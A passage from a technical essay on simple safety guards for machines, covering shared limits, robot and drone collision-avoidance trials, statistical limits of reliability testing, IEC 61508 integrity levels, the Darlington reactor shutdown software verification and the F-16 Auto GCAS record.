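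*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that separate budgets can fail even when nobody pools anything. One advertiser's results may influence its bids for ads, which influence what people see and buy, which becomes data for another advertiser's next question. The second advertiser can then learn more about a person than its own budget allows, and the guarantee can weaken in proportion to the number of advertisers. The N-guards problem can therefore be worse than the simple sum suggests, because when the machines affect one another, a separate limit may not hold even for its own machine.

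As a remedy, Tholoniat and colleagues propose a budget that all advertisers share. This bounds the total, but an attacker could register many web domains and use up the budget so that honest advertisers get no answers. Their system therefore gives each site a quota and limits how many quotas one user action can activate. An attacker then needs real visits and purchases to drain the budget, and extra domains don't help. The draft standard has adopted this method, which is far more complicated than a cap.

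A shared total can also become a common point of failure. Google checks requests to its cloud services against quotas, and because the quotas are global, it copies the quota data to every region within seconds. On 12 June 2025, an update with blank fields crashed the checking program in every region. Google's incident report, reprinted in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes faulty code that had passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing had yet triggered it. Engineers switched off the faulty part within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) lists Gmail and Spotify among the affected services.

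Google promised to make the checker "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. That is reasonable for a quota on computer use but would be dangerous for a limit that protects people, because nothing would enforce the limit when the checker failed. If the checker instead failed closed, as OSHA requires of a light curtain, its failure would stop every machine that depends on the counter.

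As a compromise, the central counter can give out the allowance in small blocks. A machine that loses contact can finish its current block and then has to stop. The total stays within the limit because the counter never gives out more than the limit, although some of the allowance may sit unused in disconnected machines. Each machine also needs its own guard to enforce the block, and that guard can be as simple as the payment guard with a running total.

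### Harms with no agreed quantity

All these remedies need a number that can be added up. For hand-arm vibration, that number depends on medical and engineering judgements. One is that doubling the vibration does as much harm as quadrupling the exposure time, and a different rule would give different totals.

For vibration that affects the whole body, such as that from a tractor seat, the European Union let each country choose between two measures. One is an eight-hour average with a limit of 1.15 metres per second squared. The other is a "vibration dose value" with a limit of 21, which adds up the fourth power of the vibration instead of the square and so gives much more weight to jolts. Ten minutes at 5 metres per second squared gives a dose value of at least 24.7, above the limit, but an eight-hour average of only 0.72. Eight hours of steady vibration at 1.2 exceeds the limit for the average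 but not for the dose value. Two guards using different measures could therefore disagree about which driver has to stop, even if both calculate correctly.

Noise raises a similar problem. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2003 directive, scientific knowledge wasn't sufficient to set precise exposure levels. Lawmakers set numbers anyway, which was probably better than waiting, but a guard that enforces those numbers can't correct any errors in them.

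Some harms lack even a disputed measure. Operators may gradually lose the skill to run a plant by hand as automation takes over, and the skill lost in a day has no accepted unit. A software agent may reveal a confidential plan through dozens of messages, each harmless when read alone. A designer could limit the number of characters sent instead, but a daily cap of 10,000 would block a long public report and let a 16-character password through. The guard would enforce the cap perfectly, but the amount of text has little to do with the harm.

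## Robot experiments with imperfect sensing and dynamics

Collisions are easier to count than leaked secrets, so researchers can directly test guards against collisions. These trials also measure quantities that the proofs and formulas assume, such as how long a camera system takes to detect a person or how far a robot slides off course on a slippery floor.

### Detecting people near a robot arm

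Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, tested a guard based on ISO/TS 15066 on a KUKA robot arm. The arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A neural network located the person in colour and depth images, and the guard slowed the arm when the person came too close. Bricher and Müller compared four networks with an ordinary laser scanner, and with an arm that had no person sensor and so always moved slowly. Each version did the task ten times, with a single test subject.

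They also measured each network's longest delay, from capturing an image until the arm had slowed down, and its error in estimating the person's distance from the camera.

| Sensing method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Depth error | Mean task time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
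| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No person sensor | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

A more accurate sensing method can require a larger gap if it takes longer to run. Outlining each body part reduced the depth error by about 6 centimetres compared with locating the joints, but the extra delay added 81 centimetres to the required gap. The two methods still tied for the shortest task time. Compared with the arm without a sensor, the laser scanner saved about two thirds as much time as the best network, even though it can't distinguish a person from a trolley.

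The comparison probably overstates the networks' advantage over the scanner, because Bricher and Müller leave the robot's stopping distance out of the required gap. Their guard slows the arm to between 5 and 20 centimetres per second, depending on the body part at risk, so that a collision would stay within the force limits. The trial therefore can't show that the arm would stop before contact. They also allow only 5 millimetres for the arm's movement before it slows, which is the distance it covers in the 3 milliseconds needed to read its joint angles. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, the arm could cross its whole reach of about a metre during the longest delay. Counting that movement would increase the gap and make the arm slow down earlier, which would reduce the best network's 15 percent saving over the scanner. Bricher and Müller call the work a feasibility study and say that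 the system isn't ready to protect anyone.

The missing stopping distance can be large. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates that weaker brakes alone add 0.70 metres to a required gap of 1.90 metres.

It's also easy to assume too short a reaction time. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes a simple guard that pushes a UR5 arm away from a person's hand as if a spring and a damper connected them. Each trial lasted more than a minute and measured how long the arm was closer to the hand than the required distance. This is more informative than counting collisions, since the arm can come too close many times before anyone gets hurt. But the required distance was based on a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, while the sensing system updated only every 0.1 seconds. It was also based on a maximum approach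 speed of 0.8 metres per second, half the usual walking speed.

Another way to reduce the gap is to tell people from machines. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, proposed a guard that ignores the approach distance when a thermal camera detects nothing warmer than 24 °C, since the approaching object is then presumably a delivery vehicle. They calculated that this would reduce the required gap from 3.5 to 1.5 metres for a robot moving at 2.5 metres per second. They tested only the thermal sensing, taking 100 readings of one person at each of eight distances. A narrow-view camera read at least 5 °C above the empty room at every distance up to 4 metres, but a wide-view camera couldn't distinguish the person from the empty room at 2.5 metres or more.

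Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that mistaking a warm vehicle for a person only slows the robot down. Failing to recognize a person is dangerous, because this guard keeps the full distance only when it has evidence of a person, whereas an ordinary guard treats anything it detects as a person. Their test included only one person, in a room at 22 °C. Even then, the narrow camera's readings were lower at close range, where the person's head was out of view and long sleeves covered the arms.

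### Safety filters on real floors

In theory, a control barrier function never falls below zero if the model and measurements are right, but on real robots it sometimes does. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports ten runs per method with a small ground robot among randomly placed obstacles. Model error and sensor noise occasionally pushed the barrier value slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same brief dip when a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian, and there too the physical safety margin covered the error.

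*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports tests of safety filters on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which walked along a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, over a sideways-sloping ramp with slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area both with no filter and with a filter that assumed no disturbance. A robust filter kept it inside in four of five runs. That is a clear improvement, but with only five runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The researchers had also recorded 5,000 steps on the same course to estimate how far the robot would slip, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform on an unfamiliar floor.

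In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested safety filters on a robot with an imperfect estimate of its own position. The tracked robot had to drive past two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. It estimated its position using a camera and motion sensors, and the certainty of that estimate varied as it moved. With a filter that left no margin for this error, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With a conventional filter that could change its speed but not its steering, the robot got stuck at the first obstacle.

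The other three filters had safety margins and had all worked in simulation, but one of them broke the safety limit on the real robot. Its margin depended on how close the robot was to the boundary but not on how uncertain the position estimate was at that moment. The simulation had used a constant bound on the error, so it hadn't exposed the problem.

A fixed margin and an adaptive one both kept the robot safe in this trial. The robot spent 35.8 seconds away from its planned path with the fixed margin and 16.6 seconds with the adaptive one. To do this, the adaptive filter searched a grid of 6,400 possible settings at every step, which took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available. Daş and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each filter, so the two may still differ in how often they fail.

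Other trials changed how an obstacle moved. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot walked between four waypoints while a small drone randomly turned towards it. The filters were trained on the assumption that the drone would keep a constant heading and speed. In one encounter, the drone turned into the robot's path, and the two collided when the robot used a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The paper's own filter avoided the collision and performed best overall, with the reachability filter second. An external system tracked both machines' positions, so the trial tested wrong predictions but not poor sensing.

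### Dodging at high speed

A drone may have no time to brake, but it can dodge. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, in *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), calculated how fast a drone can safely fly among static obstacles without slowing down. The limit is

v = R / (t + 2√(s/a))

where R is the distance at which the drone detects an obstacle, t is the delay before it reacts, s is how far it has to move sideways and a is its sideways acceleration. The square root term is the time the drone needs to speed up sideways and then come to rest again. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) later added the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

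Suppose a drone detects obstacles 2 metres away, has to move 0.8 metres sideways to avoid them and can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. The dodge takes 0.57 seconds. With an ordinary camera that has a 26-millisecond delay, the drone can fly safely at up to 3.38 metres per second. An event camera, whose pixels each signal brightness changes as they happen, reduces the delay to 7 milliseconds but raises the safe speed only to 3.49 metres per second. Doubling the detection range would double the safe speed. Range helps more here than it does for a vehicle that brakes, because the time a dodge takes doesn't depend on forward speed.

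Faster sensing matters more for very agile drones because they take less time to dodge. iHLS, a technology news site, reported a gain of about 12 percent for a drone whose thrust is 20 times its weight, roughly twice the ratio of the most powerful drones at the time. According to the University of Zurich's *Moving robot*, a later drone with event cameras dodged over 90 percent of the objects thrown at it, including a ball thrown at 10 metres per second from 3 metres away.

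In the most detailed recent trial, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) threw balls at a 2-kilogram quadrotor that detected them with radar (*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*). It dodged every ball in 20 indoor flights on a safety rope and in 39 outdoor trials without one, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres per second. Processing a radar frame took about 14 milliseconds, and the median delay from first detection to the command to dodge was 75 milliseconds indoors. Moving far enough sideways took another 330 milliseconds.

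Mandaokar and Rinner calculated a critical distance for each throw:

d = s + c(t + √(2s/a))

Here c is the closing speed, and the drone only has to reach the required sideways distance, not stop there. The drone can get clear if the guard acts before the ball is within the critical distance. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, with a delay of 75 milliseconds and an acceleration of 15 metres per second squared, that distance is about 3.2 metres.

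According to this formula, the guard acted too late in 5 of the 20 indoor flights and 7 of the 15 outdoor trials in forward flight. The drone still dodged every ball, because the formula was cautious for these throws. It assumes a perfectly aimed throw and ignores the drone's braking.

Changing one factor at a time showed where the limits lay:

- Mandaokar and Rinner replayed radar recordings of 300 throws at a stationary drone. Using every third frame reduced the number of throws in which the guard acted before the critical distance from 283 to 183.
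- By their calculation for the indoor flights, a drone that could accelerate at only 5 metres per second squared would have met the condition in 5 of 20 cases, compared with 15 at the actual 15. Raising the acceleration to 50 would have added only one more, because the guard had detected the remaining balls too late.
- Allowing for uncertainty in the tracked position made no difference in clear air, where the simpler trigger also acted in time in 283 of 300 throws. In smoke, it raised the number from 69 to 79 out of 90.

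The simpler trigger therefore did as well as the more complicated one while the radar readings were good. But it wasn't a minimal guard, since it still tracked each ball and predicted its path.

Drones can fly much faster among fixed obstacles. *FASTER* (2019) reports hardware flights at up to 3.6 metres per second with a planner that always kept a safe path ready. *MIGHTY* (2025) reached 6.7 metres per second, and *HEPP* (2025) exceeded 11 in a forest. In *LOONG* (2026), a drone completed all ten flights through indoor clutter, with an average peak speed of 14.72 metres per second. All four drones planned whole trajectories, so the results show how much main controllers have improved but leave open whether a small, separate guard could protect a drone at such speeds.

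A longer detection range can make processing time almost irrelevant. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates from measured camera performance that a drone can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger aircraft at 525 metres. In a head-on approach, this leaves 14.35 seconds to react to the six-rotor drone and 13.12 seconds to react to the larger aircraft. The larger aircraft leaves slightly less time because it approaches faster.

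### How much a perfect record shows

If every trial has the same chance of failure, 59 successful dodges in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten successful flights are compatible with a rate as high as about 26 percent. Showing that a guard fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and any change to the sensor or software could require restarting the count.

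Before the flights, Mandaokar and Rinner ran the radar guard live on a stationary drone, and it issued a command to dodge in only 89 percent of 390 throws. For a tennis ball in smoke, the figure was 70 percent. Radar's main advantage over cameras is that it works in poor visibility, but none of the flights took place in smoke because the indoor tracking system couldn't work in it.

These trials omit some hazards by design. The radar guard ignores anything moving over the ground at less than 1 metre per second, to avoid false alarms from walls and other fixed objects. Mandaokar and Rinner note that this also filters out people walking slowly. A drone that dodges every ball could therefore still fly straight at a person, and more throws would not reveal the problem.

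*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* contrasts earlier laboratory tests, which assumed ideal sensing, with a production site where equipment blocks the camera's view and people don't follow scripted movements. Bricher and Müller found that one of their networks failed to detect a person at all in certain poses, even in the laboratory. The average delay and depth error don't capture such a failure, because the guard has no position from which to calculate a distance.

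## How small a safety function must be to be verified

Industrial safety standards often demand failure rates so low that trials such as the drone flights cannot demonstrate them. Engineers therefore have to check a guard's design and program as well as test it, which is practical only if the guard is small.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. It deals with safety functions one at a time, and a risk analysis assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year, the levels set these limits:

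| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

Machine builders often use ISO 13849 instead. It has five performance levels, a to e. Level e covers the same failure rates as SIL 3, and no level corresponds to SIL 4.

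Engineers can calculate the failure rate for random hardware faults, such as a worn relay or a broken wire, because manufacturers know how often each part fails. Suppose a light curtain fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the logic unit 1 × 10⁻⁸ times and the relays 4 × 10⁻⁸ times. The total is 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the SIL 3 band.

A software error is a systematic fault. It is in the program from the start and appears whenever the inputs trigger it, so it has no wear rate. IEC 61508 prescribes design, review and testing methods for these faults, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), but nobody knows what failure rate the methods achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still can't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves.

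IEC 61508 also gives designers a strong reason to keep a guard separate. If safety functions share a computer with other software, the developer must either show that the other software can't interfere with them or develop all of it to the highest level that any function on the computer needs. A developer who puts a 2,000-line guard inside a 500,000-line controller could therefore have to develop all 502,000 lines to the guard's level. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new edition, distinguishes spatial independence, which stops one program from changing another's data, from temporal independence, which stops it from using up the other's processor time.

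### What testing can show

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P = e^(−λT)

To show with 95 percent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁸, the upper limit for SIL 4, the test must be long enough that a program failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting P to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) without a failure. The same test for SIL 1 would take 34 years.

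Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli derived the exponential formula from the chance of failure on each input and concluded that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻⁸ per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone who knows nothing else about a program should believe after it has run for t hours without failing. Their answer was that the chance of it lasting another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 is 50 percent, but the chance of lasting another million is only about 0.1 percent.

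Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding and fixing such a fault takes a very long time and hardly improves the program.

There are several ways to shorten the test, each with a drawback:

- Running 10,000 copies at once would cut 34,000 years to 3.4. This suits a mass-produced guard, but only if the program stays the same throughout.
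- Several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran a million test inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain.
- Simulation can run faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their 2011 paper that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct.

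Guards that rarely have to act are easier to test. For a function needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the probability that it fails each time it is needed, to at most one in 10,000 for SIL 4. About 30,000 successful trials would demonstrate that, which takes three weeks at one trial a minute. The trials must be independent and resemble real emergencies. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

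### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear power station, east of Toronto, has four reactors. Each has two shutdown systems, which are independent of each other and of the computers that run the reactor. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Both are guards that read sensors for neutron levels, pressure and coolant flow, compare the readings with limits, and shut the reactor down if necessary. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), these shutdown systems were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to use software.

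The most detailed account is *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which draws on interviews with people on all sides. The programs were small. The one for the rods had about 2,500 executable lines (1,362 of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler) and nearly 20,000 lines of comments. The one for the liquid had about 13,000 lines of Pascal, although that count may include lines that aren't executable.

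By 1987, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, doubted that the software met its requirements and hired the computer scientist David Parnas to advise it. Parnas found the programs too poorly documented and structured for anyone to review properly, and recommended rewriting them. Ontario Hydro, which operated the station, refused, arguing that the software had a good test record and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. In January 1989, Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection of the existing code instead.

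Three teams did the work, almost entirely by hand:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every range of inputs.
2. Another team worked from the code and made a table for each routine, showing what it actually computed.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.

The teams then presented the results to the regulator, whose consultant Richard Taylor wrote many of the proofs again to check them.

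One routine shows why this took so long. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a member of the verification team, includes the code that averages readings from twelve neutron detectors in groups of three. The code processes one detector per run and keeps partial sums between runs. A table has to state the result directly instead, such as "if at least one reading in the group is valid and the sum is within limits, output the average of the valid readings; otherwise, output a default value". The routine has 34 executable lines, and its tables would fill about 21 pages.

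Inspectors checked the first system from August to November 1989 and the second from January to February 1990. Up to 30 people worked on the inspections at once, for an estimated total of 35 person-years. Even if they had to check all of the roughly 26,000 lines in the higher counts, they averaged only about three lines per person per working day.

Estimates of the cost of verification differ widely. Craigen and colleagues report that it cost C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly puts it at more than $18 million, based on a rough calculation that seems to assume 60 people, twice the peak number in the survey, working 60-hour weeks for a year. Even C$4 million was four times what Ontario Hydro had hoped to save by using computers. Delay was more expensive still, at C$20 million in interest for each month without a licence.

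Parnas told the survey that the inspection had revealed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro maintained that the software had never had a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues partly agree with Parnas. They conclude that the inspectors found discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in a few instances where safety was at issue.

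The regulator granted a full-power licence in February 1990, but in its letter it called the software "unsuitable in the longer term" and ordered a redesign because it would be hard to maintain. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the licence allowed no changes, since even a small one might have meant repeating the whole inspection. Parnas agreed that the station should have its licence, but still believed that rewriting the programs first would have made verification quicker.

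Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer designed the replacement for verification from the start. They used a separate module for each feature that was likely to change, and they gave constants as ranges so that engineers could adjust a limit within its range without a new proof. Each routine read all its inputs, then calculated, then wrote its outputs. Verification had two smaller steps, from requirements to design and from design to code, and Lawford and Wassyng describe how a program called PVS checked most of the proofs for the first step. The redesign suggests that a guard's length is only part of what makes it small enough to verify. A program that keeps partial sums between runs takes far more work to check than one of the same length that doesn't.

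Memory also makes testing harder. If a guard's response depends on earlier readings, testers have to try histories of readings instead of single readings. The engineers at Darlington therefore debated restarting the software periodically to limit the length of those histories, and partly did so.

### Whether the specification prevents the harm

The inspection at Darlington checked whether the program met its specification. It did not check whether meeting the specification would keep people safe. Kelly complains of an "extensive focus on meeting requirements but not on meeting objectives" and believes the whole exercise didn't make the station any safer. That seems too harsh if Parnas is right about the major error. But if the engineers had set the pressure limit too high, every table would have matched and the reactor would still have shut down too late.

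The same gap exists for any guard. For example, the safety filter on the cart that hit the wall on a wet floor followed its formula exactly.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. A bridge builder can allow for such differences by making the beams thicker. Software has no equivalent, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. According to Kelly, the proofs at Darlington also left out the compiler, the timing and the small operating system kernel on one of the computers.

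Better specifications can narrow the gap, though none covers a hazard that nobody foresaw. Parnas would have written Darlington's requirements in terms of physical quantities, such as the pressure in a pipe, instead of the numbers that reached the computer. The verification argument would then have had to include the sensors.

### Larger programs and machine-checked proofs

The feasible size has grown since Darlington, mainly because computers now check the proofs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C match a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a program checked every step. The proof took about 20 person-years, or about 11 excluding tool development.

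The number of lines per person-year was no higher than at Darlington, but the result was better. A tired inspector can overlook a mismatch between two tables, but a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. After a change to the code, the checker can also recheck the whole proof and show which parts need repair, while Darlington's inspectors would have had to recheck their documents by hand. The original proof still assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembler were correct.

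If a kernel of this kind provably stops the main controller from writing to a small guard's memory, the controller and guard can share a computer without the controller's code having to meet the guard's SIL. The developer still has to show that the controller can't use up the guard's processor time.

The need for skilled labour still limits how much engineers can verify. In *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, a study of control systems in the nuclear sector, O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025) note that formal methods usually need rare and often expensive skills. AI should lower this cost because it can now write long machine-checked proofs. Engineers don't have to trust the AI, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof. Simplex is similar in that a simple, verified module supervises a complex controller. But people still have to confirm that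 the specification describes what they want, so as proofs get cheaper, the number of lines of code engineers can verify will probably grow faster than the number of hazards they can rule out.

The third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), clarifies the requirements for formal methods in its software part and adds new ones for developers' tools. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a group that promotes the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date in *Standards Development*.

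### Learned detectors and motion models

A motion model may add very little code. For example, the stopping distance v²/(2a) takes one line, and engineers can prove that the program calculates it correctly. They also need to measure the braking strength a in the worst conditions. A table of 10⁸ precomputed values takes more work to verify. The developer has to verify the program that produced the table or check the table with another program, as researchers did for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

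A neural network that finds people in camera images poses a different problem, because nobody can write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person. A proof can show that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network will detect someone in a dark coat. Most of the evidence has to come from test data, so the limits of statistical testing apply again.

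Suppose a robot's guard needs SIL 2, so it may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and people approach the arm ten times an hour. The detector may then miss at most one approach in 10 million, even if nothing else in the guard fails. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. Video doesn't provide them quickly, because a thousand frames of one person in one coat amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

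Timing is another obstacle. Bricher and Müller write that IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 require worst-case response times that allow for hardware faults and communication delays. In their trial of person detectors, they ran each network for five minutes and used the longest delay they saw, but a rare delay could easily be longer.

The general standard, IEC 61508, gives little direct help. Its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. The general part of the third edition clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but IEC's summary of the changes indicates that the related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance for the rest.

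ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers such guidance but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers AI that developers can handle with existing safety standards, such as a small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards aren't enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence. A neural person detector might qualify with a narrow task, representative test data and a separate check on its output.
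- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

ISO and IEC then began work on a successor, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. A technical specification is a step below a full international standard, so following TS 22440 would provide an organised argument for a learned detector, but not the long record of use that supports a light curtain.

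European law is stricter about who checks safety functions that use machine learning. Under the European Union's 2023 machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can't certify safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning themselves. An independent body must assess them. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space and record data on its safety-related decisions. The wording leaves room for argument over whether this covers a network that learns during development and never changes after sale. An independent assessor would face the same shortage of evidence as the manufacturer in either case.

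Designers can avoid much of this by keeping the network out of the safety function, as with the forecast that could only lower a robot's speed. A laser scanner, set for the arm's full speed, stops the arm when anything comes too close, and the network can only slow the arm earlier. The scanner and its stop circuit then need a SIL, but the network doesn't. But the scanner also stops the arm for every trolley that comes too close, so the factory loses much of the time it could have saved with a detector that tells people from objects.

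## The record of deployed guards that predict motion

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its guard needs a model to predict which escape maneuvers are still possible. Fighter jets and airliners both have such guards, and their records help show whether a guard that relies on a model is still worth having.

### A guard against flying into the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, such crashes account for 75 percent of deaths in the F-16 fighter. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent them. It is a software update that works in four steps:

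1. It uses GPS to find the aircraft's position on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started now.
3. It compares this path with the terrain around and ahead of the aircraft.
4. If any further delay would make the recovery fail, it takes control and pulls the aircraft up. At a safe altitude, it returns control to the pilot.

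Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. It takes one second to roll upright and loses 141 metres of height in that time. It then pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, following a circle with a radius of v²/a = 1,000 metres, and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 45°) = 293 metres before it is level. The total loss is 434 metres. At 300 metres per second, the same recovery takes 871 metres, so increasing the speed by half doubles the height the jet needs.

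A fixed height limit would have the same drawback as a fixed trigger distance for a braking vehicle. At 434 metres it would be too low for the faster dive, and at 871 metres it would prevent the low flying that fighter pilots do on purpose. Neither setting would help a jet in level flight towards a cliff, because the limit only uses height above the ground directly below. The map and the prediction can detect the cliff ahead, which no fixed threshold could do.

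AFRL describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant". Starting this late keeps the guard from interrupting pilots who are flying low but still in control, which would give them a good reason to turn it off. But it also leaves little room for errors in the map, the position or the predicted path. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is the main controller, the automatic pull-up is the backup, and the guard switches to it at the edge of the recoverable set.

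Because the guard relies on a map, it can't avoid another aircraft or a mast that is missing from the map. A wrong GPS position would make it check the wrong piece of ground. An engine failure or a stall may make the pull-up impossible. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog, so a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery.

### What eleven saves show

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration.

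Each of these saves is fairly convincing on its own. With most warning systems, it's hard to know whether the pilot would have recovered anyway, but Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, when a pilot who hasn't reacted has almost no time left to do so.

The count of saves is weaker evidence of how often the guard works, because it leaves out every case in which the guard should have acted and didn't. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but even 11 saves with no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a 98 percent success rate at that confidence from saves alone would take about 149 in a row. AFRL's figure presumably comes from an analysis of earlier crashes instead.

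Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure on 103 test flights. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.2 percent, if real emergencies resemble the tests. But the test pilots chose when and where to dive, and they could intervene.

If the guard fails to act and the aircraft crashes, investigators will look for the reason, but if the pilot pulls up just in time, nobody may notice the failure unless someone reviews the flight data.

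The number of chances a guard has had to prevent a crash is also uncertain. About a year after the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on the F-35A, 92 percent of its F-35As had the software, but Asia Times reported that it hadn't yet saved any. Perhaps no F-35A had been about to hit the ground, so the lack of saves doesn't suggest the guard was faulty.

A better measure would be the number of crashes into terrain per flight hour, with and without the system. This comparison could still mislead, because Auto GCAS went first to F-16s with digital flight controls, which are newer and may differ from older jets in other ways that affect safety. Crashes of jets without the system belong in the comparison, but they aren't misses by the system. Taiwan, for example, lost an F-16V in the sea in January 2026 while its fleet was still waiting for Auto GCAS. According to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*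 (2026), Taiwan's military then asked a US general to speed up the work, and the United States released new flight control software for testing in July.

### From hand-written rules to an optimized table

The corresponding system for collisions between aircraft is TCAS II, which all large passenger and cargo aircraft carry. Unlike the other guards, it only advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, and the pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre.

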